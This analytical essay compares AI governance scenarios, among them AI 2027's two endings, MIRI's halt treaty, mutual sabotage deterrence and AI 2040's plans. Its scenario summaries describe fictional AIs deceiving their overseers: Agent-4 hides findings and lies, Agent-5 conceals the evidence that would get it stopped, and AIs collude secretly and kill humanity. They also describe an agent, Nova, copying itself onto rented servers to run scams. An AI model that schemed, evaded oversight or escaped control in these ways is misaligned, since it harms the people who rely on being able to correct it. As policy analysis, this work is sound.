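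The AI Futures Project says that public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment lead the committee to vote to slow down. Both are also present in the race branch, and no new evidence separates the branches, so the outcome depends on how a few people weigh the same warning. A committee's membership could lead it to vote 6–4 for racing almost every time, so the narrow margin doesn't mean that the two results are equally likely.

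### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick changes that make the warning signs disappear, and its leaders convince themselves that they have fixed the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop it and ensures that none appears, so the committee gives it more freedom.

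DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader, who fears both American power and misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public supports talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees to carry on. This is as clear a choice between racing and slowing down as the committee's vote, and China is willing to pause, but AI 2027 does not branch here.

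The government then helps hand over control to Agent-5. In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders begin consulting it, and most who have access use it for hours every day. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and commanders set aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. The US and Chinese governments both create special economic zones without the usual regulations, and by the end of the year the zones' factories make a million robots a month.

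In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty and replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, which those systems designed together. It is supposed to serve both nations but serves the two misaligned AIs instead. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

On this path, the American government rejects a treaty, brings Agent-5 into its own offices and armed forces, waives regulations for the factories and signs the final deal. If officials had decided differently at any of the early steps, the story would have had to take another course.

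### The slowdown ending

After a vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its group of alignment experts about five times as large. The researchers question isolated copies about the same past research, catch them in contradictory lies and find that Agent-4 had hidden discoveries that would have helped people understand it. This evidence persuades OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

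In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, and the American and Chinese systems are about equally capable.

The state's largest intervention makes up for the loss. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, as officials had planned in August. American companies together hold about 70 per cent, but the remaining 20 per cent is too scattered or too important elsewhere to combine. OpenBrain goes from having twice as much compute as DeepCent to five times as much, which allows it to regain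 the lead with a design that was slower at first.

The merger also changes the Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve changes to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the most powerful models, which makes it harder for any of them to use superintelligence to plot against the others.

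In December China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a complete halt, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but do nothing. The AI Futures Project describes the obstacle as political. Inspectors could check that chips were switched off, and a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of a country's former compute could do research at only about 5 per cent of the former speed, but neither side trusts the checks or wants to look as if it is giving in. Washington instead tightens export controls and requires chips to report their location.

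By January 2028, about three months into the slowdown, a new model called Safer-2 matches what Agent-4 could do in October. In February the president asks Safer-3 for advice and chooses a strategy summarised as "We win, they lose" over other options, including a deal with China. By then, American cyberattacks have slowed China's progress by 40 per cent. In April some alignment researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain continues with Safer-4, a superintelligence, but DeepCent is close behind and they don't get it.

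| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote, October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| DeepCent's position | Three months behind in November 2027 | Level in December 2027 |
| American compute | No merger | OpenBrain goes from 20 to 50 per cent of the world total |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Deal with China | 2029 | July 2028 |
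| Authors of the deal | Two misaligned AIs | An aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one |
| Result | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People survive, under great American power |

The slowdown the committee chooses delays superintelligence by only about four months. It is valuable because OpenBrain uses the time to switch to a design that people can inspect and to find a training method that gives the AI the intended goals.

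The final deal resembles the one in the race ending. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China in return for resources in space. The two systems agree on a public treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want and a secret one that betrays China. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Consensus-1, which enforces the deal, replaces the AIs on both sides, and each country can check that the other is installing the new chips. Around 2030, the Chinese AI helps bring down the Chinese government.

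In both branches, human diplomats fail to agree on a verified slowdown, and a treaty comes only after superintelligent systems design it. *AI 2027* therefore gives a pessimistic picture of arms control negotiated by people, even in its hopeful ending.

The slowdown ending also leaves open who will rule the United States. The committee controls the most powerful AI during the 2028 election and gives both parties the same access, partly on principle and partly for fear of whistleblowers. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project considers it plausible that the committee later gives up its monopoly, perhaps to Congress, but also plausible that it seizes power permanently. The government's reaction thus reduces the danger from the AI but creates a small group that could become a dictatorship.

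### What the order of writing implies

The team wrote the race ending first and then the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the second "overall more difficult" because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. They looked for the most likely path from the same branch point that would leave people in control, but even that path could be unlikely.

The slowdown ending is also only one possible result of a vote to slow down. The slowdown could fail, for example because the researchers find no contradictions in Agent-4's answers or because China attacks Taiwan. The committee could also race on and be lucky, if Agent-4 turned out to be harmless. AI 2027 notes that many people at the leading AI companies expect something like this, because they think the AI won't be misaligned in the first place. The scenario has no ending for either a failed slowdown or a lucky race.

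The vote also depends on an alarm that might never come. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4. If nobody did, OpenBrain would carry on without any vote, so the total chance of racing is

P(race) = P(no alarm) + P(alarm) × P(vote to race | alarm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm has an even chance of occurring, and that if it does, the committee is equally likely to vote for racing or slowing down. If racing continues without an alarm, its total probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. Two endings given similar prominence can therefore have very different probabilities, even if the vote is equally likely to go either way.

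### Lucky breaks

The AI safety researcher Max Harms has objected that the slowdown ending relies on lucky breaks, and the plot supports him. Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and its cybersecurity, yet it lets people lock its shared memory and question its copies one by one. The isolated copies fail to agree on a story, and the discoveries they concealed are simple enough for people to understand. The heads of five rival companies give up their projects without a lawsuit, and China considers war but does not start one.

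The happy ending depends on the United States solving alignment and China failing at it, and China's failure is the strangest piece of luck. Beijing chooses a hasty alignment method that doesn't work, and the resulting AI is willing to betray China for a share of space. If the method had worked, Safer-4 would have faced an AI that bargained loyally for China, and the United States would probably have got a worse deal.

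The AI Futures Project concedes much of this in the scenario's notes. It writes that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and calls it a best guess about how people could "successfully muddle through", with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles. It does not offer the ending as a plan. This answers the charge of naivety, but it strengthens the case against reading the ending as an ordinary forecast of what follows a slowdown. Judging what a government gains by slowing down requires an estimate of the chance of success after a vote to slow, and the scenario doesn't give one.

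The objection is limited because several of the lucky breaks also result from decisions. OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's lies only because the company stops, brings in outsiders and isolates the copies. Slowing down may not make success likely, but it makes some kinds of luck possible. This fits the team's view that slowing down was the better of the two choices, though the team endorses neither ending as a whole.

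### Too passive, or too competent

The scenario's government could be called passive. It knows by January 2027 that a model might be able to survive on its own, by February that China has stolen it, and by July that a public model could help make a biological weapon. Yet it sets up real oversight only in October, after a newspaper embarrasses it. Congress demands documents and, in the slowdown ending, sends money to displaced workers, but it passes no law that restrains the company, and the courts play no part.

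AI 2027 says the government reacts slowly because few people see the newest systems and the rest find the predictions too much like science fiction. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that most people, including most experts, seem to have underestimated AI progress over the past decade. This is a reasonable explanation for a slow start, but it is weaker for the summer of 2027, when OpenBrain has publicly announced AGI and most Americans dislike it. Opposition members of Congress want to stop AI by then, and Congress might hold up funding or attach conditions to it. The story does not explain why these members fail.

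The opposite complaint is that the government acts too effectively once it does act. It vets most of OpenBrain's staff within two months and combines the compute of six companies in about a month. The Defense Production Act might not support such a merger against the owners' will, and *AI 2027* avoids this difficulty by having the owners agree. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that resistance from the chief executives would make the plan "a huge political and legal nightmare", and suggest that the government might win their support by including them. In the slowdown ending, the executives accept token payments and get seats in the new organisation.

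The two complaints are compatible, since a government can be late to notice a danger and quick once it acts. If the government were more passive than the story assumes, there might be no committee and no vote, and OpenBrain would race by default. A less competent government would mainly damage the slowdown ending. If the merger took six months, or one rival sued, OpenBrain would have lost its lead in October with no extra compute to win it back. Committee members who foresaw this would also have less reason to vote for slowing down.

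### Three companies instead of one

AI 2027 assumes a single American front-runner. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, with three close competitors. A closer race changes the government's position even if its officials and their fears stay the same.

In *AI 2027*, one contract and one committee are enough to slow frontier AI development in the US because every domestic rival is months behind OpenBrain. If three companies were close together instead, a vote to slow down at one would give the lead to the other two. The White House would have to persuade or compel all three, and a company that wanted to be cautious would need the state to restrain its competitors. In the scenario, the trailing companies lobby for regulation in July and fail because the president already favours OpenBrain. That lobbying might end differently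 with three nearly equal companies, since he would have some reason to listen to each of them.

Merging compute also becomes harder. The five trailing companies give up their projects partly because they are losing and want to join the winner's. A company only a few weeks behind the leader would have much more to lose, and the government would first have to choose a winner. But officials would no longer depend on a single company's account of its AI. A rival's model could test Agent-4, and the rival's researchers would have a strong incentive to report what they found. Misaligned systems at different companies might make deals, though, as the American and Chinese AIs do in both endings.

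The government's role also depends on whether Agent-4 escapes. In the scenario it doesn't try, because it expects to gain more by appearing loyal and designing its successor. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this prediction could be wrong. A misaligned AI might struggle to control its successor's goals, might expect only hasty corrections if caught, and could act more freely outside the company's data centres. If Agent-4 had escaped in September, the Oversight Committee would have had little left to decide. Switching off OpenBrain's copies would not stop copies running elsewhere, and the rogue AI plan that a few officials drafted in August would matter most. The government would have to find the escaped copies, shut down the computers they used and perhaps ask China for help before it knew whether the other companies' systems were safe.

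## Scenario sets that list government reactions without weighing them

*AI 2027* follows one American government and branches once, at a committee vote. Other writers describe several possible government reactions, what each would require and where it might lead, but do not estimate how likely each one is. They develop the ideas of an international halt and of a standoff in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, both of which *AI 2027* treats only briefly. *AI 2040* later included versions of both among its president's options.

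### MIRI's four scenarios

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team grouped about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI.

The team favours Off Switch and Halt, in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide and later use them. It separates these steps because a country can help to build the off switch (the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment) without agreeing that anyone should use it yet. Governments would need some shared understanding of the danger and would need to know where the world's AI chips are. The halt would have three stages: an emergency response, perhaps to a misaligned AI that has copied itself out of its developer's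 data centre; a pause of months or years; and a moratorium that could last decades. As precedents, the team cites the treaty that bans biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It concedes that these are imperfect because countries often gave up little in the short term when they banned a technology, whereas AI will be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before progress has to stop.

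In US National Project, Washington tightens security at the labs, restricts exports and races to build superintelligence before China, much as Aschenbrenner predicts. To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, overcome any limits on hardware or software, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid a war and stay in control of its AI. It would then have to turn its technical lead into decisive power over other countries without producing a dictatorship at home. The team writes that the superintelligence would also have to turn out, "miraculously", to be aligned.

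Light-Touch extends the arrangement of 2025, in which private companies ran AI development and governments interfered little. The government might help the companies guard their models but would leave their executives in charge. The team thinks this is likely in the short term but untenable in the long term, because governments will not stand aside once private models matter for national security. Until then, it expects that companies will race each other and that foreign spies will steal their models. It also rejects the proposal to spend heavily on defensive technology, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

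In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Each must be able to see what its rival is doing and disrupt it before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Security at the labs therefore has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival's spies.

The team rated each scenario against four dangers, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

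| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt does best mainly because of the first column. The team believes that misaligned superintelligence is the default result of current methods and that alignment may take decades to solve, so it considers loss of control unlikely only under a long halt. A reader who expects alignment to be easier would lower the "high" ratings for the National Project and Light-Touch and give more weight to the drawbacks the team lists for a halt, such as slower benefits from AI. The ratings are the team's judgement, and it offers no calculation to support them.

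### How a halt would work

Six months later, members of the same team drafted the treaty that their preferred scenario requires, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an executive council that could later admit other states with leverage over AI. They estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. The coalition would therefore try to bring in every country, offering security and access to AI infrastructure and imposing sanctions where those offers failed.

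The treaty limits training by the number of operations used. Developers could freely carry out training runs below 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and the treaty would ban new runs above 10²⁴. The *AI 2027* team estimates that GPT-4 used about twenty times the 10²⁴ limit in 2023. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they set the limit low because they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

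A limit on operations is useful only if inspectors can find the computers. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The coalition would track new chips as they are made and search for existing ones through company reports, sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to data centres to check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Better tamper-proof devices on the chips might eventually replace some of these visits.

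Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 running at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A small group could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold undetected quite easily, but a banned run would take it a long time unless it secretly linked several clusters.

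The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers do the same with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). A capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today would then need only 10²², and developers could reach it without any monitoring. A single discovery can also cut the requirement suddenly. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have brought a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of ordinary progress.

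The coalition would therefore ban research that leads towards more capable general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because researchers can have ideas anywhere, without the building and power supply that a data centre needs. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as necessary because a limit on chips alone would gradually stop working.

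They also consider an easier option, which is to wait and pause later. They argue that governments must stop development before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards they would have to control every computer able to run it as well as the few able to train it. By this argument, the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* votes too late for a simple halt, because OpenBrain has already finished Agent-4 and thieves could copy the model that the safety team wants to shelve.

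Critics may worry that a regime that tracks chips and researchers would be useful to a dictator. Scher and colleagues concede some risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Another objection is that the treaty keeps the chips, so a country that withdrew could start racing quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept having less warning because keeping the chips lets current AI services continue and makes the treaty easier to win support for.

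The restrictions would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and governments could control misuse. If a country outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and under the halt too, sabotage would be the last resort. The drafters admit that the treaty could fail from within if leaders came to fear a rival's secret project more than the danger of building superintelligence.

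Scher and colleagues devote far less of the proposal to why governments would sign. They write that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough, and that leaders would find the will if they understood the danger. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as past arms control did. The proposal is therefore mainly a detailed account of what governments could do after they agree to a halt. Like Aschenbrenner in his argument for The Project, Scher and colleagues move rather quickly from the need for action to the expectation that governments will act once they understand the danger.

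### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that the world can reach a standoff without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still destroy it. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

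If China sees the United States approaching superintelligence, it has a reason to stop the project. The Americans could lose control of it and endanger China, or keep control and might be able to dominate China. Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. Once both governments know this, a bid for dominance looks likely to fail, so neither has much to gain from trying.

The threat is a series of increasingly open attacks. A state would start with espionage, then covertly sabotage training, for example by bribing insiders or corrupting data so that the finished model performs poorly. This covert sabotage is modelled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If covert sabotage failed, the state could openly hack the cooling or power systems of data centres. It might then bomb them, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably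 be unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, a much stronger claim than the MIRI team makes for its sabotage scenario. They argue that a state could not protect a project well enough. They say nothing can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, while an underground one might take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars. Enemies could also sabotage the underground site during construction.

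They reject both of the more ambitious reactions on MIRI's list. They argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. A national project would be visible from space, and a large share of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They expect China would attack it before it finished. MIRI's draft treaty addresses the verification problem with inspections and penalties. It does less about military demand for these abilities, beyond the hope that generals will come to fear superintelligence too.

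*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that also opposes a race, criticises *Superintelligence Strategy*. It notes that AI improves partly through better algorithms and hardware, and doubts that sabotage would stop those improvements. Researchers would still know their methods after an attack destroyed a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues aim their threat of sabotage at large projects, which are vulnerable for now. For a future in which development needs fewer chips, they suggest that AI systems could inspect projects without revealing their secrets, an idea they call speculative. If the operations needed really fall threefold each year, that future is fairly close, and the targets will become smaller and harder to find.

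*Against racing to AGI* also considers the case where projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that insiders and hackers will always find a way in, and that states should agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But companies also need good computer security against thieves and terrorists, so a state cannot easily promise to leave its labs open to a rival state. If covert sabotage stopped working, leaders would have to choose between bombing a rival and letting it win.

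Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff needs upkeep. They want both sides to state in advance which actions would provoke which attacks, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that merely serves customers. They mention joint off-switches as a way to make the standoff more stable. The MIRI team suspects that countries could get enough visibility only through close coordination, which would make the threat of sabotage resemble the off switch MIRI proposes. The two proposals differ most at the beginning, because MIRI's requires rivals to agree before they restrain each other, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear to restrain them first.

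### Five futures without a British response

The Government Office for Science left British policy out of *AI Scenarios 2030*, so only foreign governments react in its five scenarios, mostly as background to which Britain must adapt. The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses to AI, and global cooperation.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What other states do |
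|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows | Use trade controls on AI inputs; China gains on the United States |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, and open models nearly match closed ones | Conflict disrupts chip supplies; China supplies most countries outside the US and Europe |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, with people still supervising | Allies agree safety standards but struggle to check compliance |
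| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work and displaces many workers | Nations gain and lose economic power suddenly; Britain depends more on the United States |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The United States and China race and neglect safety |

In Take-Off, AI systems acquire hidden goals during training and come to control critical systems. The situation is similar to the one in *AI 2027*, but Take-Off ends where a government would have to respond. An official can ask what powers a minister would need at that point, or which earlier policy might have prevented the situation.

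The design is less useful for thinking about countries that Britain hopes to influence. By excluding British policy, the office also excludes any effect that British diplomacy might have on cooperation. At the highest score for global cooperation, nations agree on shared standards but continue strategic competition and the military use of AI. The office warns that its scores do not mark absolute limits, but no scenario comes near an international halt, so officials who rely on the set will not have to consider what Britain would do if the United States and China proposed one.

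In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI and public opposition deters some organisations from using it. British ministers would probably react, but the rules of the exercise also exclude this. The office acknowledges that public trust could become one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to significant government intervention, which is outside the scenarios' scope.

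### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The five futures from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) include government action, and each has two endings. CFG's researchers reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, whose answers can combine in 512 ways. Two of the nine are about government reactions. One is whether Washington and Beijing both launch large AI projects to outdo each other, and the other is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models.

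CFG then discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an arms race in any world where AI cannot speed up AI research at least threefold, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Its assumption about governments is debatable, because a state might race if it believes AI will soon be decisive, or to get better hacking tools.

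The Arms Race scenario starts in mid-2026, when the leading American company shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The president responds with a secret partnership between the government and three labs, known to about 200 people. China discovers it, merges its own companies' efforts and later steals American models. In February 2028 an American cyberattack disables much of the power supply to China's main project but delays the project by only a month.

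MAIM appears to fail in this part of the story. The attack does not persuade China's leader to give up. He grows more desperate, and in July he proposes a pause in military AI development, linked to his demands over Taiwan. Washington refuses because it could not verify the pause. The story does not refute Hendrycks and colleagues, since the attack could have been written as more successful, but it raises an objection they should answer. A state that has suffered some damage and expects to lose the race may escalate instead of accepting a stalemate.

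The two endings differ in what China does next. If it invades Taiwan, largely automated forces fight a war in which each side strikes the other's data centres. If it blockades the island instead and threatens nuclear action, the American president agrees to pause some military AI programmes, and foreign auditors move into data centres and chip factories. CFG originally expected an arms race to end in acute conflict and added the more restrained ending after outside experts questioned that expectation.

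In the Diplomacy scenario, researchers publish evidence in 2026 that a commercial model has developed power-seeking tendencies, but policymakers pay little attention. In late 2027, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. The sum is small, but the public can understand the story. The president asks American companies to pause deployments, and governments hold a summit and fund safety research before development resumes.

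By 2029 one company wants governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. The American and Chinese leaders agree only to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, and let them keep developing such models. This protects people from terrorists who might misuse a public model, but does much less about the danger the company had raised, that people could lose control of a model during training.

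The endings Licensed Utopia and Unstable Pause start from the same agreement between governments and differ mainly in whether scientists solve a technical problem in time. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, and countries later sign a treaty that licenses advanced development and taxes the licence holders. In Unstable Pause, the research goes badly, partly because of the government's restrictions. Foreign institutes and universities cannot study models that nobody may release, so they test their safety methods on weaker ones. In 2031 the president allows a limited trial of the new systems, and China does the same within days.

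### Choosing a policy without probabilities

Leaving out probabilities has advantages. The Government Office for Science argues that officials face deep uncertainty that they cannot reduce by calculating. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided that policymakers would learn more from the paths themselves. A list can also include an unlikely but disastrous reaction, such as a strike on a data centre, that the month-by-month method of *AI 2027* would tend to drop.

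The cost appears when someone has to choose. MIRI's ratings describe each scenario as if it had come about, but a government can only try for a halt, and the attempt may fail. Let p be the chance of success. Call the risk of catastrophe under a working halt H, the risk after a failed attempt F, and the risk from the best alternative, say a national project, N. Trying for the halt lowers the total risk if

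p × H + (1 − p) × F < N

Suppose, using invented numbers, that H is 5 per cent, F is 50 per cent and N is 40 per cent. The attempt is then worth making only if p is above 22 per cent. If F is at most N, so that a failed attempt leaves the world no worse off than the alternative, even a tiny chance of success is enough. The MIRI team could defend its preference by claiming that F is at most N, since it argues that the equipment for an off switch would help against terrorism and other threats even if nobody ever used the switch. A critic who thinks a failed halt would waste the American lead would need an estimate of p, which the agenda does not give.

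A reader also couldn't simply assign weights to the scenarios in these lists, because weighted branches must be mutually exclusive and many of these scenarios overlap. Threat of Sabotage could arise during a national project, a national project could turn into a halt, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios. A forecaster would first have to redefine the scenarios so that they don't overlap, for example by asking only which reaction governments will have adopted by a certain date.

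The number of CFG's endings also doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Its researchers left out worlds with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policy, not because they thought those worlds unlikely.

These documents also contain some forecasts without numbers. The MIRI team calls Light-Touch "untenable", and Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual sabotage the default. Both are claiming that one reaction is much more likely than another, and a percentage would have made each claim easier to test.

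A policy that helps in every scenario is useful even when the scenarios have no probabilities attached. Tracking the location of advanced chips comes close to being such a policy. Inspectors would need that information to enforce a halt, a national project would need it to keep chips from its rivals, and Hendrycks and colleagues want it used to prevent smuggling to terrorists. But who should have the information depends on the scenario. A halt requires the United States and China to share it with each other, while under mutual sabotage the shared information would show each side what to attack.

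## AI 2040 and its five paths from 2029

Chip tracking is also the foundation of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's successor to *AI 2027*. The story branches in 2029, when a new American president must choose among five plans: a verified slowdown with China (Plan A), sabotage of China (Plan B), a short slowdown that uses up part of the American lead (Plan C), a race (Plan D) and an indefinite shutdown (Plan S). Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, has estimated how most of these plans would turn out.

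### Which government is a forecast

*AI 2040* is a recommendation, so it treats the two governments differently. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, writes in Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have reason to. The scenario therefore assumes that Washington offers a deal but forecasts that Beijing accepts it, a prediction critics can dispute.

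The consequences of the deal are also forecasts, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements as they stood on 4 October. Hamamoto wrote the guide with the help of AI, checked it against the originals and corrected several figures from its first version. The scenario is still being revised, so its numbers differ between accounts.

Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, complained that it was hard to tell which parts the authors want to happen and which they added for realism. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the responses by the blogger thezvi (2026), lead author Thomas Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

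### The road to 2029

In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act, which does not fundamentally change the situation. AI then becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 election. By then the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and both candidates propose increasingly dramatic ideas. Repeated shocks convince officials they have lost control of events, but analysts insist that if the United States slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage.

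Voters thus have some influence on the decision, unlike in *AI 2027*, where a committee of ten decides in secret. The president in *AI 2040* also decides earlier, before any company has fully automated its programming, whereas the committee votes after OpenBrain has built Agent-4.

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the election would lead to this choice. The reader argued that politicians may worry about both AI and China without connecting the two, and that only a politician who sees AI as a race with China would seek a deal with China to control it. The reader also thought that taking over the unpopular AI companies would be easier to campaign on.

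### Four paths without a verified slowdown

If the president chooses Plan D, the government promises light regulation and the companies race through the intelligence explosion. By Lifland's definition, the companies still spend at least 1 per cent of their resources on safety. By early 2030, AI can do all the coding, and AI software research goes 5 times as fast as in 2026. It goes 250 times as fast by late 2030 and 10,000 times as fast by early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. For what happens next, *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* calls the plan "atrocious". It predicts that the companies would lose control of their AIs, and says that a chief executive or president who did keep control might become a dictator. It also warns of a world war, because other powers would see that an American intelligence explosion was about to leave them at America's mercy.

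In Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. Middle powers, including Britain, India and Japan, push for a deal. China insists on checking compliance itself, but Washington refuses to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and the talks fail. The leading lab grudgingly pauses just before it can automate all its research. When rivals close in, the companies tell the president they can use 20 per cent of their compute for safety and still stay comfortably ahead of China. They resume, and the story joins the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* rates this outcome as better than racing but still bad, because a few months would not be enough for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

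Lifland defines Plan C as a scenario in which a lab slows down by at least a month and there is no domestic regulation. He also assesses a variant, Plan C+, in which the government uses domestic regulation to slow the companies by at least two months. It may add measures such as export controls, but it does not sabotage China.

Under Plan B, the president merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the major American labs into one project that the president ultimately controls. This closely resembles Aschenbrenner's Project, so nationalization appears in *AI 2040*, but only alongside hostility to China. Other countries may share in the benefits if they follow American rules, but they cannot satisfactorily check that America follows them too. Cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 advisers are pressing the president to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating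 towards war. *AI 2040* expresses "complicated feelings" about Plan B because, done well, it might gain more time than Plan C, but it also raises the concern that a government would carry out the sabotage without the slowdown.

The plan letters have changed meaning since the team's earlier work. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the project's blog, Plan B covered both sabotaging uncooperative projects and using up the lead, while Plan C was a race in which at least one leading company cared somewhat about alignment.

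Plan S resembles MIRI's halt. A new president says nobody should build god and seeks a global moratorium, and China agrees. Governments ban research into better algorithms and check that most existing chips are not running large training jobs, but people can keep using current models. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99 per cent of the world's AI compute and all advanced chip factories. Covert projects appear in many places, but progress is at least ten times slower than before, partly because AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. AI 2040 says Plan S might be better than Plan A, but it prefers Plan A because it expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse, plausibly within a decade or so, after which companies would start racing again with less safety research to draw on.

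### What Plan A requires of both governments

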